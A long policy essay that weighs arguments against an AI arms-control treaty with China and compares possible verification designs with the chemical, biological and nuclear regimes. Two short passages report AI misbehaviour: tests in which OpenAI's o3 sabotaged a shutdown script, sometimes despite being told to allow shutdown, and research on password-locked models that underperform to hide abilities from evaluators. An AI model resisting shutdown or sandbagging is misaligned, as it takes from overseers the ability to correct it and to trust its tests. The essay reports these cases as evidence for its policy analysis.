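Sceptics of AI arms control oppose signing a treaty because they expect the United States to obey it and its rivals to cheat. If a treaty outlawed some military use of AI, the Pentagon would have to stop that use, because American companies and courts would hold the government to the law.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against AI arms control with China in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and develop its own AI as fast as it can. Ferguson (2026), a technology investor and policy analyst, also argues against a treaty in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, mostly for reasons that would apply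 to any rival.

| Argument | Does it depend on China? |
|---|---|
| AI is a general-purpose capability, so nobody can count or cap it | No |
| Inspections would help spies | No |
| Rivals hostile enough to need arms control cannot agree on it | No |
| Sharing a technology under international rules spreads its military use | No |
| A slowdown helps the country that is behind | Only because China is behind at present |
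| The rival will cheat while the United States obeys | Partly; any government that its own courts cannot restrain could do this, but the intention to cheat is a claim about China |
| China wants a treaty in order to gain an advantage | Yes |

### A capability rather than a weapon

Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count. In their view, AI is more like industrial strength, and countries compete for the chips, factories, engineers and electricity that go into it. The same model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and a protein design without any change that an inspector could find. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude 4.7 largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, working from a conversation with one of them.

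The argument is strong against a ban on military uses of general-purpose models. But Dodge and Hochberg go too far when they claim that computing power and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", because inspectors could count chips. They also want strict controls on chips, including those already sold, and a government could not enforce an embargo on chips without keeping track of them.

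Ferguson's better example is small drones. Their inputs include 3D printers, drone designs, explosives, chips and open-source models, all of which are already widespread and fairly easy to hide. Ukraine makes between 10,000 and 20,000 drones a day, and chips are becoming cheap enough to put AI in every one. Ferguson concludes that limits would need universal compliance and that this is unattainable. For small drones he is nearly right, since a militia or a middling power outside a treaty could build the drones that treaty members had given up.

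Many treaties work without universal participation. New START bound two countries while seven others kept nuclear weapons outside it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than half a century without India, Pakistan or Israel. A treaty needs to include only the countries whose cheating would matter to the others, and for frontier AI training there are still few of them.

Ferguson also objects that every major power guards its own AI while trying to penetrate or mislead its rivals' systems, so inspections would create opportunities for espionage. This objection is harder to answer than the charge that China would cheat, because it applies even if both countries intend to comply. An American laboratory that trusted China to observe the limit might still not want Chinese inspectors near its model weights.

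### Gray's paradox

The most general argument against arms control predates modern AI. In *House of Cards* (1992), the British-American strategist Colin Gray argued that countries need arms control when they might go to war, but the hostility that makes war possible also prevents them from agreeing on anything important. Countries friendly enough to agree have little need to. On this view, weapons are a symptom of a political quarrel, so a treaty that addresses only the weapons will fail. Dodge and Hochberg think the outlook is even worse for AI, because governments cannot separate military AI from commercial AI.

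The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their weapons during the Cold War. In May 1972, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, President Nixon went to Moscow and signed two agreements. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each country's defences against the other's missiles. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, attributes such agreements to pragmatism, since both superpowers wanted to reduce the risk of a war neither could win.

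Gray's defenders can explain some of this away. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries put more warheads on each missile. The INF Treaty came after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy, as Gray would have expected. The ABM Treaty is harder to dismiss, because it lasted thirty years, through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. But limiting missile defences was no great sacrifice for either country, because neither had a very good one.

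The expiry of New START in February 2026 supports a weaker version of Gray's thesis, that treaties seldom last once the political conditions that produced them change. New START was the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. In Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. Their declaration did not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

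Still, the United States and Russia exchanged data and inspected each other's missile bases for years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A treaty that lasts a decade is a failure only if it was supposed to be permanent. Supporters of a limit on AI mainly want time to make the technology safer, so a limit that lasted a decade would be a great success.

### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries pool nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes under a new international agency. The programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, gave many countries research reactors and trained their scientists. Dodge and Hochberg call it a discouraging precedent because some of the technology and scientists ended up in weapons programmes. They conclude that international rules for a dual-use technology do not restrain a country determined to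 make weapons and may even help it.

India is the best-known case. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Dodge and Hochberg also cite work on Pakistan and Iran, which received foreign training and reactors.

However, they write that such transfers "occasionally" reached weapons programmes, a much weaker claim than their conclusion. Civilian technology also continued to spread under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and made inspections part of the bargain. South Korea and Sweden both explored nuclear weapons, gave them up and built large civilian nuclear industries. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today.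 Alliances and American pressure deserve some of the credit. Ferguson, who does not favour an AI treaty, calls the nuclear regime as a whole "remarkably successful".

The comparison is more worrying for AI than the nuclear record alone suggests. A country with a reactor still has to extract the plutonium and build a bomb, which gives inspectors a chance to notice, whereas a country that receives a powerful model already has the capability. McNamara observes that nuclear weapons are hard to copy well, while many AI technologies are easy to copy once invented. An AI treaty that promised members the technology itself in return for restraint might therefore do what Dodge and Hochberg fear.

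Their immediate concern is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. They describe it as an attempt to write the rules of AI while spreading the technology to China and its allies. Three days after they published, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai (Gokce 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but not the United States.

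WAICO's stated plans focus more on spreading AI than on restricting it. They include a platform to match supply with demand, according to Anadolu's *What to expect from China’s global AI conference*. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, at the conference's opening, promised 5,000 training places over five years. None of this is arms control, because WAICO's members have not agreed to give anything up. WAICO also cannot slow down American laboratories, because the United States has not joined.

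### Who gains from a slowdown

Dodge and Hochberg say that China favours arms control partly because it is behind in the most capable models and in the chips that run them. China would gain if it sped up while everyone else slowed down, but if all of them really stopped, the gap would stay roughly where it was.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how an agreement can preserve a lead. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With few exceptions, they also agreed not to build new ones for ten years. The battleship limits held until the mid-1930s. But the treaty limited only the size of cruisers, not their number, so navies competed in those. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty, and the limits expired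 two years later. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

The naval treaty spared its members an expensive race for more than a decade, though sceptics can cite the *Yamato* as proof that such treaties fail when it matters. The treaty may also have served Japan better than the Japanese officers thought, since American shipyards could have outbuilt Japan's. A fair judgement of who gains from a treaty has to compare it with what would have happened without it, because a freeze helps whichever side would otherwise have lost ground.

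Sceptics disagree about whether the American lead in AI is shrinking or could grow. Ferguson thinks China is approaching parity, in which case a freeze that both countries observed would favour the United States. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of key inputs could last another five to ten years. If the United States could use that time to extend its lead, a freeze would prevent it from doing so.

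China's attitude to nuclear weapons also casts doubt on the idea that countries behind in a race want limits. It has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and so has less reason to accept a limit, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Beijing wants the other two to make large cuts first. It might well take the same view of AI and accept a ceiling that let it catch up, but reject a rule that allotted chips in a fixed ratio, as the naval treaty allotted tonnage. An American negotiator would want the fixed ratio rather than the ceiling.

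### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg expect American courts and agencies to enforce an AI treaty at home, and the Chinese Communist Party to prevent its enforcement in China. The prediction about the United States is plausible, and Morrow's findings on democracies in wartime support it.

To support the second half of their argument, Dodge and Hochberg compare China with the Soviet Union and with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles. Germany is a poor comparison because the victors of the First World War imposed limits on it without accepting similar ones themselves. Dodge and Hochberg also acknowledge that the victors knew Germany was cheating, and they blame the lack of political will to respond. Better inspections would not have helped, but this history is a reason to plan a response to cheating before signing a treaty.

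The Soviet record is worse for supporters of arms control, mainly because of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. But it also includes violations that the United States discovered and reversed. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Software, however, is much harder to detect than a large radar.

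Neither case is evidence about China. Dodge and Hochberg judge China mainly by its conduct under trade agreements, but its arms-control record is more relevant and more mixed. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has admitted the convention's inspectors, though American reports have questioned whether some Chinese research complies with the chemical and biological weapons conventions.

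A treaty can tolerate some risk of cheating if discovery comes soon enough. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, as Finke estimates, and stops, while China secretly continues at its old pace. If American intelligence finds out after three months, the United States resumes with a lead of four months. If it takes seven months, the lead is gone. A secret project would probably move more slowly because it would have to hide its chips, but it might move faster if AI were doing much of the research. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on how quickly inspectors or spies could discover a violation, as well as on China's character.

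### The talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026, and AI has been on the agenda. At the White House in September, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue's name sounds more ambitious than it is, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

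Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a further agreement, on human involvement in military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation" should begin without a human.

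The second version requires far less, since a general could order a campaign and then leave every choice of target to software. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it.

Competition continued alongside the talks. In September, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump said the same month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

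Ferguson predicted roughly this outcome in June, with cooperation to keep AI from starting a war by accident or helping terrorists, but no strategic limits. It also fits Dodge and Hochberg's view that no treaty will restrain cutting-edge work in autocracies, but it doesn't support their harsher judgment that international governance of AI is "an attack vector". A warning channel takes no capability away from the United States, and it could help even if China kept none of its other promises.

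The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron launched on 9 November, was an even easier test. Companies that signed promised to disclose their models' known risks, keep a means of shutting the models down, and support outside evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate", according to the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It sets no limit on what anyone may build. Even so, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The Dutch government lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

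The refusals support the claim that leading powers resist even mild commitments, but do not fit the claim that China has "a strong preference" for AI arms control because it plans to sign and cheat. A government with that plan would presumably have signed such an undemanding declaration, unless it saw no point in signing without the United States.

### Denial, defence and open models

Dodge and Hochberg also want to control AI, but without China's agreement. They propose export controls on chips, chipmaking tools, software, access to cloud computing and the movement of skilled people. These controls have one clear advantage over a treaty, because they still slow a rival somewhat if it evades some of them, while a treaty the rival violates can slow only the country that complies.

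Dodge and Hochberg recommend an embargo, but their own evidence shows how much one can leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers thought to contain restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. These are failures of an embargo, yet Dodge and Hochberg take them as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty. A treaty would at least give inspectors a right to enter Chinese data centres, which an export ban does not.

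An embargo also loses force as China learns to make its own chips. Some people have therefore proposed that the United States trade its export controls for a safety treaty. Ferguson rejects this idea, but its supporters reason that if the controls will lose most of their value within ten years, the United States can get more for them now than later.

Other sceptics would rely on AI for defence. Dodge and Hochberg write that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, and Ferguson argues that only AI could stop an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones. This is a good argument against banning all military AI, but a weak one against the ICRC's proposal, which could still allow such defences.

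In computer security, restriction and defence can work together. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old. Anthropic gave selected defenders access before any general release. Dodge and Hochberg object that this only delayed the danger, but defenders need that delay to repair their systems.

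Supporters of open development would rather give everyone the model, so that a small hospital could look for its own flaws without waiting for a company to select it for access. They also argue that open models keep a few companies from controlling the technology, a concern close to Leo XIV's about monopoly. But attackers would get the model on the same day, and they need only one unrepaired flaw. The case for open release is more convincing for models whose dangers defenders can already handle. Like supporters of open development, Dodge and Hochberg oppose a treaty, but they would be unlikely to accept open release because they want to keep American technology from China.

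Neither denial nor defence addresses the danger of a model that its own makers cannot control. Dodge and Hochberg raise this danger themselves, citing tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. The tests were contrived, and o3 is now an old model. Yet Dodge and Hochberg think the results make it "incredibly important" to control the spread of such systems, and then recommend going "as quickly as possible", even though an American lead would not protect Americans from a model that its American makers could not control.

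### "Regulatory capture"

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by supporting rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford. Anthropic can pay for risk assessments and make room for government evaluators more easily than a start-up can.

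Sacks was criticizing a proposed American law, but his charge also applies to treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and admits other countries only if they forgo nuclear weapons, an arrangement Indian leaders have called "nuclear apartheid". A limit on training could similarly protect whichever companies were ahead when it took effect.

Exempting small developers would remove part of the problem, and the MIRI draft does exempt the smallest training runs. The draft would also stop Anthropic from training larger models, which a company interested only in profit would have little reason to want. But an exemption would not help a rival that hoped to overtake Anthropic, because the rival would have to cross the threshold to do so.

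A company's interest in a rule also does not make the rule wrong. The chemical company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, when it endorsed international limits on them in 1986. The limits worked, although DuPont stood to profit from selling substitutes. Opponents of regulation have interests too. Ferguson discloses investments in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, some of which could lose money under a limit on computing power. Ferguson's and Amodei's interests are reasons to check their arguments carefully, but they do not show that the arguments are wrong.

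## Can forbidden AI be told apart from permitted AI?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that one AI model can do civilian and military work without any change that an inspector could find. If so, governments could not tell whether a rival was keeping a treaty that forbade some AI and allowed the rest. But nearly every weapon that states have limited has a civilian counterpart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and a pesticide factory has much of the equipment needed to make nerve gas. States have agreed to limit some of these technologies and failed to agree on others, so dual use alone cannot explain the failures.

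### Detection and disclosure

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two properties of a technology affect whether governments can agree to control it. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely armies and the economy use it. If a technology is hard to distinguish, a rival needs more information to detect cheating and often has to send inspectors. If it is also highly integrated, those inspectors will see things the treaty doesn't cover, such as other weapons or trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", where governments refuse the inspections that an agreement would need.

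Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970, early spacecraft: agreements, with little trouble from dual use | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements, checked by national intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, spacecraft since 1970: no agreements on limits |

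Within a decade, it became possible to tell Soviet long-range missiles apart from space rockets. When the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was keeping its missiles in hardened silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known sites above ground. American intelligence could tell them apart, so the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

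Harmless spacecraft, by contrast, were hard to tell apart from weapons. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both built craft that could approach a satellite to repair it or to wreck it. When they discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted it to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove the shuttle harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help, but that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

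Vaynman and Volpe grade 23 of the 29 cases as strongly supporting their theory, but some of these are weaker evidence than the grade suggests. For example, they count the lack of any treaty limiting motor vehicles as strong support, though probably few governments wanted one.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They judge distinguishability by four attributes, and military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI on almost all of them. Military and civilian models are the same kind of file, and developers build them the same way until the final fine-tuning. Deployment can differ, since the Pentagon runs models on classified networks, but a rival cannot see into those. Finally, converting a model may take hours, far less time than turning a merchant ship into a warship. AI is also highly integrated, because it is easy to copy and armies and businesses use it for all sorts of work.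 An inspector who studied a targeting program might learn how it recognises tanks, and therefore how to hide tanks from it.

This conclusion is reasonable for military uses of general-purpose models, but there are two reasons not to extend it to every limit on AI. First, Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, yet they left enabling technologies such as electricity out of their study because these are not weapons in themselves, so they did not test their findings on this kind of technology. Second, their argument concerns telling military AI from civilian AI, which some limits do not require. MIRI's ceiling on training would apply to an army and an online retailer alike, so inspectors would only have to tell large training runs from small ones. Disclosure would still be a problem because the inspectors would be working inside data centres that hold other people's secrets.

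The treaties on chemical and biological weapons are a useful test of the theory. Vaynman and Volpe score both technologies since 1953 as little used by armies, widely used by civilians, and hard to sort into military and civilian uses. Yet they put modern biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it. The scores alone do not explain why only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

### Chemical weapons: a ban by purpose, with lists

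The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its intended use. Toxic chemicals count as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", in the wording published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The exception applies only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. For example, police may use tear gas against rioters, but the parties promise not to use the same gas as a method of warfare, according to the treaty text reproduced by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre.

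Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which tell them where to look.

| Schedule | Kind of chemical | Example | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few or no peaceful uses | Sarin, a nerve agent | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Plants that handle more than a set amount declare it, usually from one tonne a year |
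| 3 | Made in bulk by industry | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a poison gas in the First World War | Plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year declare it |

Companies report to their governments, which report to the OPCW. OPCW inspectors visit some of the plants to compare the declarations with the equipment and records, and to look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Countries must also declare large plants that make many ordinary organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

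The purpose rule bans chemical weapons that the lists omit, and the lists determine which chemicals must be routinely declared. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. Its purpose already made it illegal as a weapon, but routine declarations did not cover it until the parties changed the lists the following year. Chlorine is still unlisted because waterworks and factories everywhere use it, but attacking people with it is a violation.

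If routine visits cannot settle a suspicion, any party may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, whereas the MIRI draft would require council approval for each inspection. The host may cover sensitive equipment, which limits what inspectors learn about other secrets.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, though the OPCW's staff must stay ready for one (OPCW, 2025). Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, discussed using one after a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people. Syria's patron was Russia, and Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that countries do not use challenge inspections against violators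 with a great-power patron.

The convention has 193 parties, and by 2023 the OPCW had overseen the destruction of every stockpile they declared, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. But a party may not declare everything it has. Syria joined in 2013, and for a time its chemical weapons seemed to be gone. Since March 2025, under a new Syrian government, inspectors have visited 20 locations and collected 19 samples and thousands of documents. The OPCW (2026) reported in April that the old government may have been obliged to declare at least two of these locations. A UN official told the Security Council that more than a hundred other sites may have been involved, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

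### Biological weapons: a ban by purpose alone

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it bans by purpose. Its parties may not develop or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that this wording applies even to pathogens nobody has discovered yet. But the convention has no schedules, compulsory declarations or inspectors.

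The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then broke it on a huge scale. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company while developing germ weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other governments could not prove them wrong. As Wasil and colleagues note, it took defectors to expose the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

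Inspectors might not have settled the matter either. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Soviet institutes, where their hosts said the equipment was for vaccine research or defence. The visit made the experts more suspicious, but the same fermenter can grow anthrax for a weapon or a vaccine.

UN inspectors in Iraq had more success in 1995, because they could compare quantities. Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for 17 tonnes, and that July it admitted having produced germ-warfare agents in bulk. It continued to deny having put them into weapons until August, when the former head of its weapons programmes defected. The case was unusual, however, because the Security Council had given the inspectors sweeping powers after Iraq lost a war.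 Quantities are also generally less informative in biology than in chemistry, since a laboratory can keep one legal vial and grow a large stock from it later.

In the 1990s the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol with declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed that year. It argued that the measures would not catch cheats but would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. These are the two problems in Vaynman and Volpe's theory.

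The parties returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a long-running dispute between states that want easier access to biological materials and states that want to keep control of their exports. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of the group's report, but they have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Italy's ambassador warned that "the whole process risks imploding" if they fail, in a speech quoted in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

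Success in December would not bring inspections either. The parties broadly agree that their 2027 review conference should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, but they dispute even the phrase "legally-binding". Meanwhile they rely on voluntary reports about their laboratories. Many countries do not submit them, and *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* describes doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

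Biological weapons have nevertheless not spread widely, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. Most armies also have little use for germs, which are slow and unpredictable weapons, and this may have helped. An AI treaty could not count on the same lack of military interest.

### Both designs applied to AI

An AI treaty modelled on the chemical convention would need schedules, which would be hard to write. Chemists can list the most dangerous chemicals separately because they have few uses besides weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A Schedule 1 for AI might contain little more than programs trained to recognise and attack soldiers. General-purpose models would belong in Schedule 3, as phosgene does in the chemical convention, because of their enormous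 civilian market, even though some might be more dangerous than anything in Schedule 1.

The phrase "types and quantities" would also lose much of its meaning if applied to AI. A factory with 50 tonnes of a nerve-gas ingredient has to explain why it needs so much. An army needs only one copy of a model and can make a thousand more in an afternoon. Inspectors could count the chips available to run those copies, but a bank and an intelligence agency might both have good reasons to own thousands of chips.

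A treaty modelled on the biological convention would be easier to sign, because governments could forbid AI held for certain purposes without listing any models or admitting any inspectors. The understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military AI is similar, since nobody has explained how they would monitor it. Such a promise might restrain a government that had little interest in breaking it. Detecting a government that cheated would depend on defectors and accidents, as it did under the biological convention. An anthrax leak can kill people in the nearest town, but a secret AI project might not have an accident that outsiders could notice.

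### Four places to draw the line

Negotiators could define forbidden AI by its purpose, by what it can do in tests, by how much compute went into training it, or by whether someone has put it in a weapon. To see how these differ, suppose a logistics firm downloads a general-purpose model and fine-tunes it to read reports about lorries, roads and delays, and to rank deliveries by urgency. An army obtains this version and fine-tunes it again, on military vocabulary, to rank its own supply convoys. Later the army gives it reports about enemy convoys, and an officer uses the ranking to choose which to bomb. Finally, the army links the model to armed drones, which attack the top-ranked convoy without waiting for an officer.

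| Rule | Firm's deliveries | Army's own supplies | Enemy convoys, officer decides | Drones attack by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: no AI for choosing targets | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Capability: no model that ranks targets well in tests | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Compute: no model above a training ceiling | Depends on the original model | Depends on the original model | Depends on the original model | Depends on the original model |
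| Deployment: no weapon in which AI chooses the target | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

#### Purpose

To apply the purpose rule, an inspector would examine the reports and instructions people give the model, the logs of its answers and the orders that follow. With complete records, the inspector could classify all four uses correctly.

Without them, the inspector would have almost no evidence. When the army switches the software from its own convoys to the enemy's, it keeps the same weights on the same chips and changes only the reports it sends in. It could also switch back before an inspector arrived. This is the sceptics' strongest case, because even a perfect comparison of the files would find no difference.

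Most of the purpose rule's errors would therefore be missed violations. It could also produce false alarms, since an army that tracked enemy convoys to avoid them would have similar records. The records an inspector needs are also the ones an army at war would be least willing to show, because they reveal what it knows about the enemy and what it plans to attack.

#### Tested capability

Under a capability rule, the inspector would test the model on tasks such as ranking targets in invented battles, and forbid it if it scored too well. The owner's intentions would not matter, so the army could not avoid the ban by claiming a different purpose.

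But the firm probably could not avoid this problem either. Its model's ability to weigh urgency, distance and value comes mainly from its original training, and that ability is useful for choosing both deliveries and targets. A model that finds flaws in software would raise the same problem.

Capability tests can also miss abilities. Researchers have trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret password, and a government could use the same method to hide an ability from inspectors. It could also add the ability after the test, by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to other software.

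Missile inspectors once faced a similar problem, because the INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their different warheads gave off. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI inspectors would have to decide whether a capability is dangerous, rather than whether a substance is present. Two inspectors could agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether the capability is dangerous.

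#### Training compute

A compute rule would send the inspector to the data centre, to check chips, power use and training records. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. If the original model had 70 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, its training took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

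This is about six times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. If the developer trained the model after the treaty took effect, it would be illegal for both the firm and the army, but both could keep using it if it was older.

The rule could not separate them afterwards. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original training and well below the draft's limit on further training. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, which the draft lets anyone keep undeclared, could do it in about 45 minutes. The army could therefore prepare the model for war without breaking the rule or attracting notice.

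Compute rules also miss small models that are dangerous for a particular purpose, and they miss more of them as better algorithms reduce the compute developers need. They wrongly cover large models that do nothing harmful. Their great advantage is that a developer can calculate in advance whether a training run is legal, and an inspector can check the calculation without deciding what the model is for.

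#### Deployment in a weapon

The deployment rule is closest to the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. An inspector would examine the weapon itself, including its sensors, its processor and the code between the sensors and the trigger. The rule would not restrict the firm or the army's supply staff, and the inspector would have no reason to visit a commercial data centre.

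The rule would also not apply to the bombing officer, although the same model had ranked the same convoys. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons may think this is right because a person made the decision, but someone who wanted to keep AI out of targeting would see it as the rule's main error.

Even the drones could pass an inspection. In the example, the model runs on the army's computers and sends its orders by radio, so an inspector who opened a drone might find only a receiver, just as in a drone flown by a human. An army could also wait until after an inspection to add a weapon's autonomous mode through a software update. Inspectors could also mistake a permitted drone for a forbidden one, because a drone that uses AI only for navigation may carry a similar camera and chip.

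### What it costs to ignore purpose

Supporters of limits on frontier AI can answer the sceptics by proposing to ban any model that is too capable, or whose training run is too large, regardless of its owner or purpose. It would not matter under such a rule that the owner could change the model's use overnight. This answers the narrow objection, including Dodge and Hochberg's example of a model that writes both legal briefs and fraudulent emails, because the rule would treat both uses alike.

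The chemical convention bans sarin at little expense to industry, but a ceiling on AI would deny better models to the logistics firm, hospitals and schools in order to keep them from armies. MIRI accepts this because it fears the models themselves, in anyone's hands. A government that worried only about military use would be giving up a great deal of civilian benefit for a rule that still let armies fine-tune every model below the ceiling.

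Rules that also block beneficial AI create pressure for exemptions, and exemptions make the rules depend on a project's purpose again. The MIRI draft already allows some for medical technology. Someone would have to check that an exempted project was really medical and that its developers had not used it as cover for training a more general model. There is a precedent for such cover in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, which claimed to be making medicines.

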